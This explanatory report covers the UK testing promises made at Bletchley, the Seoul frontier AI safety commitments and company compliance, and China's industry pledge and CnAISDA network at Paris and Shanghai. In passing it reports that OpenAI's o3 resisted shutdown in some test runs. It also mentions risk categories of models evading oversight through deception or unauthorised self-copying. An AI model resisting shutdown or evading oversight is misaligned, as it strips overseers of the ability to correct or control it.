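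Britain did contribute something of its own. The testing statement describes the new AI Safety Institute as the UK's "contribution to this collaboration", which is accurate because the institute is a public body, with £100 million in public funding according to TIME. But the institute could not test an unreleased model unless its developer agreed, so Britain's contribution depended on the companies. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, made a similar point in Britain's press release, saying that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

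### Who gave the institute access

In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading developers had not given the institute access to their models before release. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, wrote in its newsletter's summary of the article that Google DeepMind had shared its models before deployment, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public, without giving the institute time to test it.

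The companies did not deny making a promise. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta's spokesperson argued that, as an American company, it should only have to comply with American regulations. People at other developers mentioned the risks of leaking trade secrets and delaying releases. Meta's answer was the most awkward for Britain, which had announced an agreement with companies, most of which were outside its jurisdiction.

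Readers of the newsletter disputed whether the companies had broken their word. One suspected that the supposed commitment was only the Bletchley testing statement, which contains no specific duties. Another thought that the companies had probably made some verbal agreement and violated its spirit, since none of them had used the obvious defence that no agreement existed. The second view fits the evidence better, because the Chair's Summary refers to company "commitments" on pre-deployment testing, though the summary doesn't establish what the companies had agreed to do.

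The AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) gave its own account in its *Fourth progress report* in May 2024. It reported "real engagement from the leading companies" since Bletchley and said it had tested one frontier model before deployment, which it did not name. TIME later reported that the institute had tested Google's Gemini Ultra before release, so that was probably the model. If so, the institute's account is compatible with Politico's.

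That month the House of Commons science committee said it was "concerned" by suggestions that the institute could not get access to unreleased models, Computer Weekly reported. The committee also called on the next government to name any developer that had refused access, according to Rowe, in *MPs on AI*. In January 2025, after a change of ruling party, the government replied that it was still working on access agreements and would legislate to put the institute on a statutory footing, according to the law firm Wiggin.

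Access had improved by then. The institute had tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, so two of the three companies that Politico had named were now cooperating. By October 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, still on a voluntary basis, according to a minister's answer to Parliament reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because of the model's hacking abilities. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). CEPA, a think tank, reports that OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have reached agreements with the institute and shared models before deployment.

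Outsiders still cannot check which companies are keeping the Bletchley promise. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had each given access to their latest models before release. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on models being tested, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. This discretion is defensible because a company might stop cooperating if officials discussed its unreleased products in public, but it also means a company can refuse the institute access without the public finding out.

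### What 16 companies promised in Seoul

The commitments that Britain and South Korea announced on 21 May 2024 were much more specific. The companies first promise to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France. The framework has to show how the company achieves three outcomes, set out in eight numbered paragraphs.

Under outcome 1, on managing risk, companies promised to:

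- assess the risks of their frontier models throughout the models' life, including before release;
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, with examples and an explanation of how they chose them;
- explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds;
- set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold;
- keep investing in their ability to do all this.

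Outcome 2 requires companies to establish internal accountability by assigning roles, responsibilities and enough resources. Outcome 3 requires them to be transparent about how they implement the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should give trusted bodies, including their home governments, the information they cannot publish, "as appropriate".

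The fourth paragraph contains the strongest promise, which covers what companies will do when a model reaches a threshold. They will continue only if they assess that the remaining risk would stay below it, and "in the extreme" they commit not to develop or deploy the model at all. The White House commitments contained no such promise. Companies agreed to test models and report on them, but they could still release a model after finding and reporting a serious danger.

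Three features weaken the promise to stop. Each company sets its own thresholds, and so could set them high. Each company also judges for itself whether a model has reached one, although a footnote says it "should be possible to assess" whether this has happened. Finally, the opening paragraph allows the companies' approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", to evolve, provided that they publish updates with their reasons. Because the promise not to develop or deploy is in paragraph IV, a literal reading would let a company drop it and still comply, as long as it publicly explained why.

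In the second paragraph of the Seoul text, the companies affirm a list of current best practices, which repeats the eight White House commitments in their original order. Nine of the 16 Seoul signatories had already made these commitments in Washington. They were new for the other seven (G42, Mistral, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu), which is one way the Seoul text extended an American pledge to companies elsewhere.

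The frameworks came from METR and Anthropic, by way of the British paper of October 2023. It is not publicly known who drafted the Seoul text, but the South Korean minister's description of it as joint work by companies and governments seems right for the central promise, since a nonprofit proposed the idea, a company tried it first, and a government then persuaded competitors to adopt it.

### The announcement and its list of regions

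The UK government used the words "historic first" in the headline of its press release. Sunak said it was a "world first" to have so many leading companies "from so many different parts of the globe" agreeing to the same commitments. He stressed the companies' geographic spread rather than their promise to stop development, which was the real novelty in the text.

The headline names North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East. Nine of the companies were American and one, Cohere, was Canadian. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute were from the United Arab Emirates. Naver, Samsung and Zhipu were the Asian companies, and Mistral was the only European one, unless one counts Google DeepMind in London. Reporters copied the format. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* repeated the phrase "historic first" and sorted the signatories by region, mistakenly placing Cohere in Europe.

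South Korea benefited from the list. Its government had taken part in the testing session at Bletchley, but no Korean company had. In Seoul, the country was both the host and the home of two signatories, Naver and Samsung, which the British release counted among "the most significant AI technology companies around the world". The only other Asian company on the list was Chinese.

Home governments also gained a practical role that other governments lack. Under the text, companies should seek their home government's input on thresholds where appropriate, and share with it information that is too sensitive to publish. South Korea acquired this role for Naver and Samsung. The Korean science minister, Lee Jong-ho, said he hoped the companies would build "cooperative networks" with the AI safety institute.

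The Korean companies were less visible than South Korea itself. The British release quotes representatives of 13 of the 16 signatories, but none from Mistral or the two Korean companies, Naver and Samsung. It also quotes four people from China: Zhipu's chief executive, a professor at Tsinghua University, the director of a research centre and the head of a Beijing-based social enterprise. None of them spoke for the Chinese government, but a reader skimming the names could easily think China had joined.

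British officials kept using "secured" after the summit. In November 2024 the institute's director and its chief technology officer wrote that "we secured commitments from 16 AI companies" (Ilott and Leung, *Our First Year*). They listed this under the institute's work on global AI governance, right after acknowledging that the companies "are ultimately responsible for the safety of their models".

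### What the states signed

Governments issued three texts of their own at Seoul. Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed a general declaration and an annex on cooperation in safety science. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the declaration. On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued the Seoul Ministerial Statement.

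The third text contains the states' closest equivalent to the companies' promise. The UK government announced that countries had agreed "for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds" for frontier AI. The countries named two kinds of capability that could pose severe risks. One is meaningful help to non-state actors in making or using chemical or biological weapons. The other is a model's ability to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

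As at Bletchley, the official summary is firmer than what ministers agreed to. They had "set the ambition of developing proposals", together with companies, academics and civil society, for discussion before the summit in France. By the same deadline, February 2025, each company had to have published thresholds and a promise to stop if it could not stay below them, while the states only had to have some proposals to discuss.

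Under the Seoul commitments, company thresholds "should align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party". If states had agreed on a limit, companies would have had an external standard to meet and would have found it harder to set their own thresholds conveniently high.

China did not sign the ministerial statement. The British notes record that Chinese officials attended in person and "engaged in" the discussions, but give no reason for China's decision not to sign. This left Zhipu in an odd position, because it had promised thresholds informed by its home government and consistent with that government's agreements, but China had stayed out of the only joint effort to agree on thresholds. The United Arab Emirates was more consistent, as its government signed the ministerial statement and both Emirati organisations signed the companies' text.

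The states do not appear to have published a shared set of thresholds, either at the Paris summit in February 2025 or since. In November 2024 Ilott and Leung wrote that the institute was working with partners "to flesh out specific thresholds". TIME reported in January 2025 that the institute was still putting together a set of capability thresholds, which might one day trigger stricter regulation. Britain and the United States did not sign the Paris summit's declaration. The states had stated only an ambition to develop proposals for discussion, so a failure was very hard to see and nobody had to announce one.

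### Who published a safety framework

The British institute followed up with the companies. McDermid, an engineer at the University of York, recounts that it led a conference at Berkeley in November 2024, where the major developers presented the frameworks they were preparing. The deadline was 10 February 2025, when the Paris summit opened.

About half of the original signatories can be shown to have met it. METR dates its list of published policies to 8 February 2025 and names Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The number may be a little higher, because METR introduces these eight with "including", or lower if METR edited the description after that date.

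The Midas Project, a watchdog group, applied a stricter test by checking every component of the promise. In a release carried by EIN Presswire (2025), it concluded that most of the 16 companies had fallen short, including Mistral and two companies that had published frameworks, Meta and xAI. Jimmy Pham, a representative of the group, said governments should ensure that companies aren't "profiting from the reputational benefits of safety promises" without keeping them.

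Four more companies joined the commitments after the summit: 01.AI, Magic, Minimax and Nvidia. By December 2025, the date of the latest full count, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The table combines this count with METR's record of what each framework contained.

| Signatories | Framework published | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting release | Conditions for halting development |
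|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Magic (joined later) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Nvidia (joined later) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Yes | No | No | No |
| IBM, Samsung | In part | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |
| Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | No | – | – | – |
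| 01.AI, Minimax (joined later) | No | – | – | – |

Only six of the 20 had all three elements. This count is slightly harsh, because the Seoul text lets a company base its thresholds on things other than capabilities, such as estimates of risk or the setting in which people use the model. Nvidia's framework, for example, sorts models into risk categories by capability, intended use and autonomy. But Cohere's framework, which is mostly about malware, discrimination and insecure code, has no condition for stopping, although the British government had put the promise to stop at the top of its press release.

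In the two partial cases, IBM summarised its existing governance practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones. South Korea's two signatories each produced a document, but METR counted only one of them, and that one contains no capability thresholds.

None of the three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, 01.AI and Minimax) had published a framework, although Chinese developers had by then signed a domestic pledge modelled on the Seoul text. DIGIT reported that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, has said it is developing a plan for existential risks. Inflection, Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute had not published frameworks either, so being Chinese does not explain the three companies' poor record.

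Some of these companies have a partial excuse, though it is weaker than it looks. The commitments apply only to frontier AI, defined as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a company well behind the leaders could argue that it had nothing to assess. But the promise to publish a framework has no such exception, and a company that signed a list of frontier developers has little basis for objecting to being treated as one.

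The frameworks that do exist score poorly. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded them and found a median score of under a fifth of the available marks. A company that adopted every leading practice already followed by any of its peers would score 51%, almost three times the median.

Frameworks have also changed since December 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published fuller versions as legal deadlines approach in the United States and the EU. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, still found that the frameworks "have weak teeth", sometimes lacking numerical thresholds or independent audits. Anthropic's row in the table is also out of date, because the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in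 February 2026. The institute has urged it to reverse changes in version 3.0 of its policy. The Seoul text allowed such a change if Anthropic published its reasons.

### What happened to the companies that did not publish

Neither host government seems to have taken any action against the companies that missed the deadline. The commitments provide for no penalty, and the change log on the British government's page lists only additions of organisations, the last made three days before the Paris summit. Sixteen months after Mistral missed the deadline, its chief executive was on the guest list for the G7 leaders' lunch at Evian.

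The remaining pressure has come from campaigners, journalists and individual politicians. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index gave xAI and Mistral failing grades, and that the highest grade, Anthropic's, was a C+.

Google DeepMind, which had published a framework, drew sharper criticism. In 2025 the campaign group PauseAI UK accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without a safety evaluation. Sixty British lawmakers signed the group's letter, according to MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers* (2025). Google has said that it shared the model with the British institute only after the release. It later gave the institute access to Gemini 3 before release, though it is unclear whether the letter influenced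 this. Publishing a framework gave critics more to cite against DeepMind than they have against a company without one.

Legislators outside Britain have gone further, turning something close to the Seoul promise into a duty that outsiders can check. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that covers thresholds for catastrophic risk. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable tiers of risk.

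Britain had no equivalent by May 2026. In a Commons exchange that month, recorded by Westminster Brief, a minister listed existing laws on AI and added that there were "some voluntary requirements on top of that". Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, replied that the institute's pre-release work had not prevented xAI's Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images. xAI had joined the testing session at Bletchley, signed the Seoul commitments and published a framework.

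## How China presented its safety network and industry pledges at the 2025 Paris summit

Only one Chinese company, Zhipu, signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. Seven months later, 17 Chinese companies signed a domestic safety pledge, and in February 2025 China sent a vice premier to the next summit, in Paris. He promoted a diplomatic initiative of President Xi Jinping's and does not seem to have mentioned the pledge, though he could have presented it as China's answer to Seoul. Chinese academics launched CnAISDA, a network of research institutions, at a side event. The vice president of the state research institute that had drafted the pledge mentioned it briefly there, which seems to be the only recorded reference to it in Paris.

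### What 17 Chinese companies promised

China's AI Industry Alliance (AIIA) launched its Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments on 24 December 2024, according to *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. The alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) lists 17 signatories. They include large technology groups (Alibaba, Ant, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent), younger developers of language models (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI), ByteDance's cloud business (Volcano Engine) and five other established firms (4Paradigm, iFlytek, Megvii, SenseTime and the security company 360). The other two, China Mobile and the AI arm of China Telecom, are state-owned. Moonshot did not sign, although it released a reasoning model that competed with OpenAI's o1 at around that time.

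In the text, the companies describe the commitments as "industry self-regulation" and say they are launching them themselves. But the industry ministry's research institute, CAICT (2026), writes in its blue book on AI safety governance that it researched, drafted and released the text through AIIA. The text is still a company pledge, because only companies promise anything in it, but the state was closely involved through the institute and the state-owned companies that signed.

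Singer (2025) writes in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that CAICT officials led AIIA working groups in 2019 and 2020 that produced recommendations and a joint pledge on self-discipline. The recommendations became a basis for China's regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

The December 2024 text has six commitments, and most of them have a counterpart in the Seoul text.

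| Commitment | What the Chinese companies promise | How the Seoul commitments compare |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk management | A leader responsible for safety, specialist teams, "realistic safety risk baselines", suitable measures for open-source releases | Also ask for clear roles and resources; require thresholds for severe risks; no clause on open source |
| 2. Testing | Red-teaming before a release or update; checks on reasoning and on performance in fields such as healthcare, finance and law | Also ask for tests before release, but aimed at severe risks |
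| 3. Data security | Detection of poisoned training data, encryption, access controls | Focus on protecting unreleased model weights |
| 4. Infrastructure | Regular penetration tests, a plan for responding to incidents | Only a general promise to invest in cybersecurity |
| 5. Transparency | Disclosure of safety measures, capabilities, limitations and risks | Similar, plus a published safety framework by February 2025 |
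| 6. Research | Work on risks from AI agents and robots; use of AI for society's problems | Similar |

Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found that some of the language in both texts was identical and concluded that Seoul had directly inspired the Chinese text. This is very plausible, because Zhipu had signed both and, according to Singer, the creators of the Seoul commitments had approached other Chinese companies before that summit. He also sees a pattern in which China launches a domestic version of foreign ideas about AI governance, in the Communist Party's vocabulary, before adopting them. For example, China published its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration.

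### Baselines instead of thresholds

The Chinese text lacks the central promise of the Seoul commitments, which is to set thresholds for severe risks and halt any model that cannot stay below them. The Chinese signatories promise to define "baselines" for risk and to set out how they will identify and reduce risks, but they don't promise to publish the baselines or hold back a model that fails to meet them.

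The two texts also address different risks. The Seoul commitments are about "severe risks", a phrase with no equivalent in the Chinese text. Singer writes that under both texts companies would use red-teaming to identify severe threats, but this is a generous reading of the Chinese one, which covers tests of safety, reliability and performance in ordinary commercial fields. The closest it comes to catastrophic risk is in the sixth commitment, where companies promise to study "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots but not to limit what they release.

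Singer suggests an economic reason for the omission. The Chinese government wanted AI to raise growth and was trying to reassure an industry that remembered the regulatory crackdown of the pandemic years, so red lines may have looked too restrictive. Existing law may also have played a part. Developers of public chatbots and image generators in China must register them with the government, and 238 systems were registered in 2024, according to the 2024 review in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. The process resembles licensing, so the state already had a say over what companies released. But the official tests cover content, discrimination and other domestic concerns, and a model could presumably pass them and still give useful advice on making a pathogen.

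In other respects the Chinese pledge covers more than the Seoul text. Its clause on open source matters because Chinese companies release many of the strongest open models, and a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. But the companies promise only "appropriate safety measures" and don't say what these would be.

According to Concordia AI, CAICT soon asked the signatories to describe their safety teams and evaluation datasets by 15 March 2025 so that it could compile good practices. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk and cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks as references. CAICT may have been trying to obtain some of what the text had left out. The deadline fell a month after the Paris summit, so in February CAICT had 17 signatures but little evidence of compliance to present.

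### Why China wanted a counterpart to the safety institutes

CnAISDA came out of China's absence from the international network of AI safety institutes, a diplomatic problem that had little to do with the companies. Britain and the United States announced their institutes at Bletchley in November 2023, and other governments followed. In Seoul, a group of countries that did not include China agreed to link these bodies in a network. When the network first met, in San Francisco in November 2024, it had ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Some Chinese experts attended parts of the meeting.

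DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) reports several explanations for China's exclusion that observers were discussing privately. Chinese ministries might have moved slowly because they had never set up a body of this kind. The organisers might have wanted only like-minded partners. Or Chinese officials might have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. DigiChina, a Stanford University project, does not choose between these explanations, but concludes that the lack of an institute was at least part of the reason.

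The Chinese delegation in Paris saw China's exclusion from the network as deliberate, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter whose author attended several side events there. In this view, the Biden administration had used the network to standardise model testing within the West, which would in practice create rules that China had no part in writing. Some Chinese experts worried that China would respond by building a rival system of standards.

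Several Chinese groups wanted to serve as the country's AI safety institute. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), the fullest account, draws on dozens of interviews and describes a panel in Beijing in June 2024 at which Chinese researchers welcomed the idea of a national institute. In July the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety. New institutes then appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent a Chinese safety institute. In September Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, showed a slide at the United Nations that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", but months passed without an official announcement.

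### What CnAISDA consisted of

The body that finally appeared in February 2025 was a coalition of eight existing institutions:

- two universities, Tsinghua and Peking;
- the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences;
- three laboratories: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute;
- two research bodies under the industry ministry: CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development.

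No company belongs to the coalition, although CAICT connects it to the companies' pledge. Using a coalition meant the government did not have to choose between competing institutions. Canada, France and India had also built their counterparts out of existing organisations.

The network's best-known figures have warned about AI for years. Andrew Yao, the only Turing Award winner from China, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean who advises China's State Council, co-wrote an article in *Science* on extreme risks from AI. Zeng signed a 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, became the network's main public advocate, though its website did not list her.

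In June 2025 Singer and colleagues found no sign that CnAISDA had its own staff, research teams or budget. Britain's institute, by comparison, had started with about £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's listed address and telephone number were at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

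On its website, CnAISDA described itself as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with similar bodies abroad, and its founders said that the government supported it. Concordia AI noted after the launch that state media had covered it extensively but that no government representative had publicly endorsed it. Later in 2025, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, acknowledged the government's backing, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025). The acknowledgement may have come at CnAISDA's July meeting in Shanghai, where Secrss (2025) reports that Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at the commission, spoke. CnAISDA's legal status remains unclear, and government backing does not by itself show whether it can commit the government to anything.

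### What Chinese speakers presented in Paris

China sent a more senior delegation to the Paris summit, held on 10 and 11 February 2025, than it had to Bletchley, where a vice minister led the delegation. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, a member of the Communist Party's 24-person Politburo, came to Paris as Xi Jinping's special representative.

Zhang presented a government text, Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, as a national contribution. He said it had "proposed China's solution and contributed China's wisdom", according to *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025), a report on the speech by the state news agency Xinhua. He also called for AI to serve good ends and for better global governance, and invited developers to a conference in Shanghai. The report mentions neither the companies' pledge nor CnAISDA.

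Fu Ying spoke on a panel with Yoshua Bengio at a Tony Blair Institute forum on 10 February. When asked why China had no AI safety institute, she replied that it had set up an equivalent network "with government support", according to Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025). She explained that many departments, institutions and companies in China worked on AI safety, and a network let them all take part. She disagreed with Bengio about open-source models, arguing that openness helps people find and fix flaws and that the complete opacity of some large companies' models was more worrying. She also blamed American efforts to block China's technological progress for poisoning the atmosphere for cooperation.

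In the published version of her remarks, Fu listed what China had done on AI safety: its 2017 development plan, its regulations, Xi's initiative, its signing of the Bletchley Declaration and a UN resolution on building AI capacity that more than 140 countries had supported. All of these were government actions. She mentioned that companies specialising in AI safety had emerged, but not that 17 developers had signed a pledge seven weeks earlier.

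CnAISDA held its own official side event the next day. The official list of side events described the network as the Chinese equivalent of an AI safety institute. The fullest account is *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), by the Institute for AI International Governance, one of the organisers. More than 60 experts took part, including people from the Carnegie Endowment, the University of Oxford and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of mostly American developers. Xue Lan introduced CnAISDA as a way of implementing Xi's initiative.

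According to the organisers' summary, Wei Liang, a vice president of CAICT, mentioned the companies' pledge in his speech. After listing government plans and draft standards, he said that industry had "responded proactively, taking the initiative in AI safety governance". His examples were the "Artificial Intelligence Security Commitment", along with a report on managing risks and a set of safety tests for large models. The pledge's title is slightly different here because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. The summary contains no record of him describing any of the promises, naming a signatory or saying how many companies had signed.

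The available accounts are thin evidence for treating the pledge as a national contribution in Paris, and they do not support a claim that the Chinese government presented it to the summit. Wei included the pledge in an account of China's achievements, at an event whose hosts claimed to represent China. But he was not a minister, and he credited the initiative to industry, although his own institute had written the text. He may have said more than the summary records, and Chinese officials may have raised the pledge in private meetings.

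### The six-point initiative

CnAISDA's main document at the event was a six-point initiative on international cooperation, which MLex's *Chinese association unveils AI safety, development initiative at Paris Summit* (2025) attributed to a "semi-governmental" organisation. In it the network called for:

1. a global framework with the United Nations at its centre, in which safety institutes would share good practice and countries could curb dangerous models;
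2. joint action against disinformation and against the use of AI by terrorists and organised criminals;
3. scientific agreement on risks and red lines, and more spending on safety research;
4. more sharing of information between researchers, companies and governments;
5. international research networks and expert panels to assess risks;
6. help for developing countries in governing AI.

In the English version of the third point, CnAISDA wants to "set early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The network was calling for thresholds and red lines worldwide weeks after CAICT, one of its members, had written a pledge for Chinese companies that contained neither.

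The Chinese version, which Singer and colleagues reproduce beside the English, is weaker on this point. It calls for early warnings about such systems but does not use the word "thresholds". The difference may be a translator's choice, but the English wording is more demanding, because a threshold has to be set at a specific level, while a warning system only has to alert people to danger. Foreign safety institutes would have read the English version.

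The initiative consists of proposals addressed mostly to governments and "the international community". It contains no promise by the Chinese government or any Chinese company to do something by a certain date.

Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, did accept thresholds at the time of the summit by signing the Seoul commitments. The British government added them to its list of signatories on 7 February, which MLex (2025) described as a significant increase in Chinese participation. Both had already promised baselines in the AIIA pledge, and they now also promised to halt a dangerous model. Geopolitechs noted that the change appeared on a website without a public announcement. Before the summit, Singer had hoped that a larger group of Chinese signatories might lead to a consensus among companies worldwide, but most of the 17 AIIA signatories did not sign the Seoul commitments.

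### Who signed the summit declaration

China signed the summit's final text, the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, as did France, India, Japan, Singapore and the EU. Concordia AI counted more than 60 signatories, while early press reports counted 58 countries, perhaps because Concordia AI's count included organisations such as the EU. The statement was mainly about developing AI and spreading its benefits, with safety and trust as conditions for doing so. Concordia AI judged that the summit did not produce concrete safety measures like those of Bletchley and Seoul.

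China does not appear to have given a specific reason for signing. It had little reason to refuse, since Zhang called for much the same things in his speech, including cooperation, inclusiveness and a balance between development and security.

The BBC reported that Britain refused to sign the declaration because of concerns about national security and global governance. A government spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on governance and did not do enough to address the harder questions about security. Britain seems to have wanted a more demanding text on security, whereas the United States complained about excessive caution. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", and criticised European regulation of technology. His speech is the best available guide to American thinking, but he did not present it as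 the reason for refusing to sign.

A state's signature on the declaration was a poor guide to what its companies did about safety. Most of the American companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published safety frameworks by December 2025, but none of the Chinese signatories had.

### A channel for safety policy or a diplomatic display

Singer and colleagues see CnAISDA as a victory for Chinese experts who are sincerely worried about catastrophic risks. Yao, Xue and Zeng had taken that position long before a national safety institute offered any diplomatic advantage. The network also kept catastrophic risk on its agenda when others were dropping it. France and India had announced their own institutes in January 2025 without discussing whether advanced AI might escape human control. The official summary of the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI included a warning of "unprecedented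 risks and challenges" and a call for systems to monitor the technology and respond to emergencies.

CnAISDA probably did not cause that shift. The Party had called for supervision of AI safety seven months before the network's Paris launch, and China added AI to its national emergency plan only two weeks after it. The same experts were advising the government throughout, so they may well have influenced both decisions without needing a new network.

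CnAISDA's members also do technical work. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, together with tests of Chinese and foreign models. The laboratory ran its evaluations with software from Britain's institute. Safety institutes elsewhere do the same kind of work, but this work appeared under the laboratory's own name, and the laboratory could have done it without joining CnAISDA.

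CnAISDA's limited resources are the first evidence that it serves as diplomatic display. It has no staff to test models, and its English-only website is of little use for persuading Chinese developers. Geopolitechs described it as "a loose network without a secretariat or executive body" and thought that the government might not have decided what it wanted. Singer and colleagues think the government backed the network mainly to take part in international discussions. Later in 2025, they found in AI Frontiers that CnAISDA had taken "little substantive action" on global risks.

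The second reading better fits what CnAISDA did in its first months, and its founders had openly announced that its function was to represent China abroad. That representation has some practical value if foreign institutes previously had no one in China to contact, and if the network sends people like Yao or Xue, who understand the risks. Whether it improves safety depends on whether they can bring back anything that changes how Chinese companies build and release models. In February 2025 the companies' only collective promise was the AIIA pledge, which did not specify any point at which they would have to stop.

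CnAISDA also needs foreign institutes to be willing to talk to it. In March 2025, a month after the launch, the United States put one of CnAISDA's members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, on the Entity List, which restricts American trade and technology transfers with listed organisations. The listing does not forbid conversation, but it is unclear what technical work on AI it allows, and researchers writing in AI Frontiers expected it to discourage contact.

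## How China presented industry pledges at the Shanghai conferences of 2025 and 2026

Five months after the Paris summit, the Chinese companies' pledge moved from a side event to the main programme of a conference that China's premier opened. On 26 July 2025, the first day of WAIC in Shanghai, a group of research institutions reissued it as the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework, adding China to the title. At the 2026 conference, which Xi Jinping opened himself, governments made the prominent promises and the companies' pledge received almost no attention.

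### A company pledge with a national title

CnAISDA organised the plenary session where the framework appeared. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that this was the first main session at WAIC to focus on AI safety. According to CAICT's announcement, Yu Xiaohui, president of CAICT and secretary-general of AIIA, released the text together with people from Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Center for Information Industry Development. At the same session, Huo Fupeng of the state economic planning agency publicly confirmed that the government backed CnAISDA. CnAISDA had received no such confirmation in Paris.

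In December 2024, the companies launched the pledge in their own name. In the new preamble, "members of" CnAISDA launch it "through industry self-regulation", although CnAISDA has no company members. Some of its institutions, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, train models, but most were announcing commitments that other organizations would have to carry out, such as testing a model before release or appointing a safety leader "within the enterprise".

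CAICT published the framework in Chinese and English. The Chinese version describes self-discipline as the key to winning society's trust, while the English version describes it as a foundation for gaining "the trust of the international community". This may only be a loose translation, but it suggests that CAICT expected the English version to serve a diplomatic purpose.

The first five commitments are unchanged, so companies still promise to set "baselines" for risk without naming a point at which they would stop. The December version of the sixth committed companies to studying the risks of AI agents and robots, including "uncontrollable elements". The July version commits them to assessing the abuse of AI in "frontier fields" and preventing abuse in "high-risk scenarios". CAICT presented this as an addition on frontier risks, but Concordia AI points out that the new wording drops agents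 and robots and does not define the risks it covers.

The revision also narrowed the pledge to people's abuse of models, whereas the old wording covered systems that might get out of control by themselves. CAICT was aware of that second danger. Its January 2026 blue book describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted being shut down in 7 of 100 runs. Yu warned at the plenary about the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which is probably what "high-risk scenarios" means.

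One of the institutions that released the companies' pledge had already worked out the kind of firm limits that the pledge lacked. The framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published that month sets out red lines and early-warning indicators for seven kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, deception and self-replication.

The seventh commitment is new. Signatories agree to take part in global discussions of AI safety, share their experience of identifying and controlling risks, and offer education and training that narrow the gap between countries and people that have AI and those that don't. The commitment would be hard to break, since attending a conference could count as keeping it. But it gave Chinese diplomats something to cite, because it was the companies' first promise addressed to foreigners.

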